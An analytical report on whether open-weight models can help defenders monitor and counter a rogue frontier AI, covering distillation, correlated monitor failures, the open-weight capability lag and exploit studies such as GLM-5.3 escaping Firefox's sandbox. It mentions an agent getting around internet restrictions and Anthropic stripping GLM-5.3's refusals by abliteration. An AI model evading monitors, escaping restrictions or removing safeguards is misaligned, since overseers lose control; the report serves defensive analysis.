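Claims that companies have copied their rivals' models without permission are harder to verify. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The American government's accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 and Graphistry's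 suspicion about GLM-5.2 are also unproven.

Similar writing habits are some evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs, but they can't show who copied whom. Epoch AI describes an analysis of favourite words and phrases that could mean DeepSeek had moved from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. The article also reports hearsay that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) looked for models that gave answers like another developer's or confused their own identity with another model's. Most of the models it tested showed strong signs of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) assumes that developers already train on competitors' outputs.

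Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. Of the three methods it considers, distillation most favours the developers who are behind. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation could let them get close to the frontier's general ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the saving from distillation alone may have been smaller.

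Distillation has other limits. Students may do better on popular benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, which matters to a defender facing an attacker who avoids familiar methods. Leading developers can also keep their strongest models private. And a student probably still needs training by trial and error to reason well in many different settings. Nathan Lambert argues more broadly in his newsletter, Interconnects, that it is a mistake to treat distillation as the main way developers catch up, because the methods that let them do so keep changing.

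### Does a student copy its teacher's flaws?

If a distilled model learned its teacher's blind spots along with its skills, adding it would protect less than you would expect from a model with a different maker. In the invented example, if distillation lowered the share of attacks that the weak model catches during a shared failure from 70% to 20%, the pair would miss 11.6% of attacks instead of 9.1%. If the weak model were so similar to its teacher that it caught only 10% of ordinary misses and nothing during a shared failure, it would be no better than a second copy, and the pair would miss 13.6%.

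Students do inherit some faults from their teachers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) found that teachers passed on their overconfidence, so that students gave fluent but false answers to questions they had previously got right. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained 20 students on one teacher's outputs, and their answers closely resembled the teacher's and one another's. However, all 20 started from identical parameters, and rival companies' models would not. A defender who bought two models with the same teacher might still pay two suppliers for little more variety than one would provide.

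A distilled model isn't an exact copy of its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled models with ordinary ones trained to follow instructions. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more often (10.5% of the time against 4.9%), but leaked information less often in a privacy test (5% against 22%). Later training can also make a distilled model less like its teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found weaker signs of distillation in models that had gone through further training than in the base models they came from.

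Filters also create differences between a teacher model and its student. If The Decoder is right that Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits because it was distilled through Anthropic's filters, it differs from its teacher mainly by being worse. That doesn't help a defender, who needs a model that catches what the teacher misses. None of these studies tested whether students of a rogue teacher would ignore that teacher's attacks.

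Avoiding distilled models wouldn't guarantee independence either. According to Interconnects, leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new training tasks and data, and developers further behind, often in China, later buy the same material at a steep discount. Two models could therefore learn the same habits from one supplier's data, even if neither was distilled from the other.

Since defenders rarely know how a model was trained, they need to test the models themselves. The most direct test is to give each candidate the attacks and flaws that the main model missed and count how many it catches. A defender with few such cases could use a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). It compresses the main model's and the candidate's answers to the same questions into one file. If that file is hardly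 larger than one model's answers compressed alone, the two models write in similar patterns.

Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more in these patterns tended to share fewer mistakes, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their answers. Shared failures beyond chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar. The relationship was modest (a correlation of −0.22), and the benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, not security. A defender could use the method to shortlist models, but would still need to test them on real misses.

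A human reviewer may be more independent of the first model than any second model would be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, far less than the errors of the AI models it tested. People can't read every log, but they could check a random sample of the events that both models classified as harmless.

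## Is the gap closing fast enough?

Open-weight models follow the best closed models far more closely than they did in 2024, but the lag has changed little since 2025. Frontier models now improve faster, so a defender who is fewer months behind may be at the same disadvantage as before. Better open-weight models also help attackers. In October 2026, an open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

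### The lag since 2023

An open-weight model took about 16 months to match GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. The Llama model scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. The table lists this case and later estimates in date order.

| Period | Lag of open-weight models | Ability | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to July 2024 | 16 months (one case) | General | Release dates |
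| 2023 to 2025 | 3 months on average | General | Epoch AI |
| January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | Cyber | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | General | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | 4–7 months | Cyber | AISI |
| October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cyber | Epoch AI |

Only two comparisons over time are fair, because in each the same organisation measured the same kind of ability twice. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Neither change is dramatic, since the average gap Epoch AI measured grew by only about one point, less than the uncertainty in the newer figure, and AISI's two ranges overlap.

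The October figure doesn't mean that open-weight models slipped back in cyber work after July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

The apparent fall from 16 months to three is also misleading, because Epoch AI's average includes the period when GPT-4 was ahead. The average is probably so much shorter because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121.5 to 134.0, so a noticeably weaker model could count as level with it.

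Other single cases are a better comparison for the 16 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, they took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

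Three eras are very few for a trend, and the last halving of the catch-up time depends on using Opus 4.5 as the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by only about 30%. Each new era also began with a closed model moving ahead, so the gap reopened before it closed.

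Developers have also been releasing closed models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days for leading developers in the reasoning era. At those rates, about two new closed models would have come out in the 8.5 months it took to match o1-preview, and almost three in the 4.8 months it took to pass Opus 4.5.

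Dborin (June 2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't take this date very seriously. When he repeated the analysis for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag barely changed over time, staying just under five months.

On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Kimi's three-month lag is short, but its score was 18 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2's on Artificial Analysis's index, at 47 to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's late-November article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June, the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed model by nine points. We can't conclude that the gap doubled, because Artificial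 Analysis had since changed its tests, partly in ways that lowered the Chinese models' scores.

### A shorter lag behind a faster frontier

The time horizon gives a way to calculate how the lag and the speed of the frontier work together. Suppose the length of task that the frontier model can complete doubles every D months. A model L months behind can do what the frontier model could do L months ago, and the frontier has gone through L/D doublings since then. So

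frontier model's horizon / weaker model's horizon = 2^(L/D)

If L and D both halve, the ratio stays the same, although the weaker model is only half as many months behind.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives values for D. AISI estimated how long each of its narrow cyber tasks would take an expert, and timed people on more than a third of them. It then worked out the length of task each model could complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

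| Lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 6–10 months (AISI, 2025) | 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7–2.4 |
| 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8–2.8 |
| 6–10 months (AISI, 2025) | 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4–4.4 |
| 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | 4 months (METR's software tasks) | 2.0–3.4 |

The lag fell by about a third, but the disadvantage grew slightly when calculated with AISI's estimated doubling time for each period. To keep the ratio at 1.7 to 2.4, the lag would have had to fall to between 3.5 and 6 months.

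The third row casts doubt on whether the disadvantage grew. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months describes progress since late 2024, a period that includes the months of the 2025 lags. If the frontier was already moving that fast in 2025, open-weight models were at a greater disadvantage then than the first row implies, and that disadvantage has since shrunk. The figures are compatible with either a small loss or a real gain for defenders since 2025.

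The lag L and the doubling time D also come from different tests. AISI measured the doubling time on short, self-contained tasks, but the seven-month lag comes from its simulated company network. The doubling time is uncertain, since leaving out any one model puts it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Only six of the self-contained tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

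Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed far above the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. If the frontier has jumped above the trend and the weaker models have not, the formula understates the disadvantage. The frontier can also jump without a new model. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network.

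If the ratio between two models' time horizons stays constant while both horizons grow, the difference in hours grows too. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute cyber tasks 80% of the time. A model with half that horizon could complete 8-minute tasks at the same rate, so only the stronger model could reliably do tasks between 8 and 16 minutes long. If the stronger model's horizon grows to 16 hours and the ratio stays at two, only that model could reliably do tasks between 8 and 16 hours long, which could include much of the work of a break-in.

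### Keeping pace or closing the flaws

Whether the gap is closing fast enough depends on the defender's task. One standard is relative and requires the defender to keep pace with the attacker. It fits tasks where the two sides react to each other, such as spotting an intruder who changes methods to avoid detection. In these tasks, a defender whose model improves every month can still lose as often as before if the attacker improves just as fast.

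The other standard is absolute, and requires only that the defender be able to find and fix the flaws that matter. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, no attacker can exploit that flaw, however capable they are. So a model that reaches the necessary level late can still do lasting good, even if the attacker's model has become better at other things.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the hopeful case for the absolute standard. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped find, then 271 more that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding a single flaw, while defenders had to check everything. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that a person can, defenders can find them first. Mozilla had not yet found any type of flaw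 that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't.

But Mozilla's comparison is with human researchers, and a rogue system at the frontier might find flaws that no person would. The two searches also suggest how much a defender could lose by using a weaker model. Opus 4.6 was only about two months older than Mythos Preview, yet it led to less than a tenth as many fixes. Some of that difference may be because Mozilla put more effort into the second search.

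Under the absolute standard, the lag is a period of exposure. Suppose frontier models can find a certain kind of flaw starting in January, and open-weight models can starting in July. If a software maker using only open-weight models needs another month to repair the flaws and deliver the fixes, attackers with frontier models have seven months to exploit them. A software maker with the frontier model would leave them one month. Its fixes would also protect customers who can't use the frontier model.

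AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. This description fits when the attackers are criminals waiting for a capable open-weight model. But a rogue system inside a leading laboratory could start looking for flaws before any outside defender had the model, so defenders might have no time to prepare.

Software makers are closing many more flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement of Mythos Preview. We can't tell from this count whether undiscovered flaws are running out. If they are, later counts should fall even as the models searching for them improve. Meanwhile, users have another fix to install for every published flaw, and attackers can learn from what is published.

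### From a security fix to an exploit

Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as a developer adds it. Epoch AI's Firefox study tested how quickly an open-weight model could use such fixes as clues.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), in Russian, gives the fullest account of the study. Epoch AI told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version came out. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes and choose flaws to exploit. It then had to escape the browser's sandbox, the sealed process that keeps a website away from the rest of the computer. An attack succeeded if it could read any file on the victim's computer after the victim opened a web page.

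GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each exploit took 12 to 48 hours and, according to Epoch AI, cost roughly $1,000. Mozilla would have needed to get fixes to users within about half a day to beat the fastest attack.

Faster updates alone would not have closed every hole, because the attack relied only partly on published fixes. GLM-5.3 escaped the sandbox through an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. This is a setback for the absolute standard, because a model well behind the frontier could still find a serious flaw in Firefox months after Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview.

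The same result also gives defenders some hope. If GLM-5.3 could find the flaw six times at about $1,000 per exploit, Mozilla could have used it to find the flaw first. A weaker model can be useful here without matching the best attacker, as long as it searches the code before the attacker does.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome without success. That is encouraging for software makers who can protect their products as well as Google does, although a better model might succeed where GLM-5.3 failed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that Epoch AI ran the Firefox tests in a specially prepared environment, and that the results don't mean any user could repeat the attack.

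Frontier models could do similar work months earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes and eight from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Its success rate isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes for each Firefox release, whereas Anthropic counted success for each fix separately.

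The study advises software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and to avoid simultaneously publishing fixes that an attacker could combine. Both measures would also help against a frontier-level rogue system, but such a system would probably need less time than GLM-5.3 did.

### What could change the gap

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap more than anything else, because leading laboratories can use their best models before anyone else has them. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the field was approaching this kind of automation. If it doubled the frontier's pace from 14 to 28 index points a year and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow from less than five points to more than nine.

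Other developers could use the same tools once they were on sale. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, said customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. A leading laboratory therefore has the greatest advantage before it releases its best model, which is also when outsiders would find a rogue copy hardest to match.

Chips are a more immediate problem for Chinese developers, who make most of the best open-weight models. Chinese companies rented computing power in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules, according to Tom's Hardware. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips, which would make it less dependent on American policy.

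Leading American developers have also made distillation harder, partly by hiding their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that this could lengthen the lag to nine months, from the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September. This is a projection, and Raschka's count of 93 days came out shortly afterwards. But if the lag in cyber work did reach nine months, and the frontier time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, frontier models could complete tasks almost four times as long as the lagging models could.

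Developers can also widen the gap by holding models back. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights set defenders back very little, because the frontier usually gains about half an index point in that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register to use their most capable cyber models. If Z.ai also required registration permanently and kept its weights closed, defenders would lose a model they could run in an emergency without anyone's permission.

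Closed developers hold models back for longer. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that only 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and public access to Fable 5, even assuming training finished as early as mid-February. The usual measure of lag starts at the release date, so it omits this delay. If the defender uses an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier, and the attacker is a model that its developer has kept internal for 114 days, the defender is almost eight months behind.

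The American government might restrict open-weight models. In August 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the United States as considering a ban on them, and Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking at ways to regulate them. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing the cyber risks of new models didn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

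Banning only Chinese models would leave American defenders with options such as Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's count, their lag behind the frontier would grow from 93 days to 177. A ban could hinder some criminals, but a rogue frontier system wouldn't need an open-weight model.

A pause at a leading laboratory narrows the gap if developers further behind keep working. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026, and in September it paused more of the work on its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Two weeks without progress would have let the others gain only about half a point. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the pauses did not hold it back for long. Delaying only the release of a finished model gives defenders no time to catch up with a rogue copy of it.

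### Is a smaller gap good news?

People who welcome a smaller gap are mostly thinking of defenders. According to Willison (2026), Mozilla's claim that defenders can now "win, decisively" came from Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cloutier and colleagues expect other developers to keep working out the leading developers' methods, because nothing stays secret forever.

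Anthropic is worried for much the same reason. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview 410 attempts each to build complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. In July, AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. On this test, GLM-5.3 came close about four months later.

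Anthropic also combined two known Chrome flaws into one exploit using GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. Epoch AI had failed against Chrome after spending about 5,000 times as much, but Anthropic had chosen two suitable flaws in advance.

The safeguards on GLM-5.3 offered little protection. Anthropic made the model less likely to refuse requests by altering its weights, a technique called abliteration, and the model could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own cyber models, so it has a commercial reason to stress this danger. But a security consultant told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2.

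Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates how well defences spread. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best for software that updates itself, because one repair can protect millions of people, and is weaker for a hospital that has to test each update on medical equipment before installing it.

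A smaller gap therefore hurts a hospital whose main threat is a criminal with a downloaded model, because the criminal gets the new abilities long before the hospital has fixed its security flaws. But it helps a defender facing a rogue frontier system. The defender gets a stronger second model to use against the system, which gains almost nothing itself from a better open-weight model.
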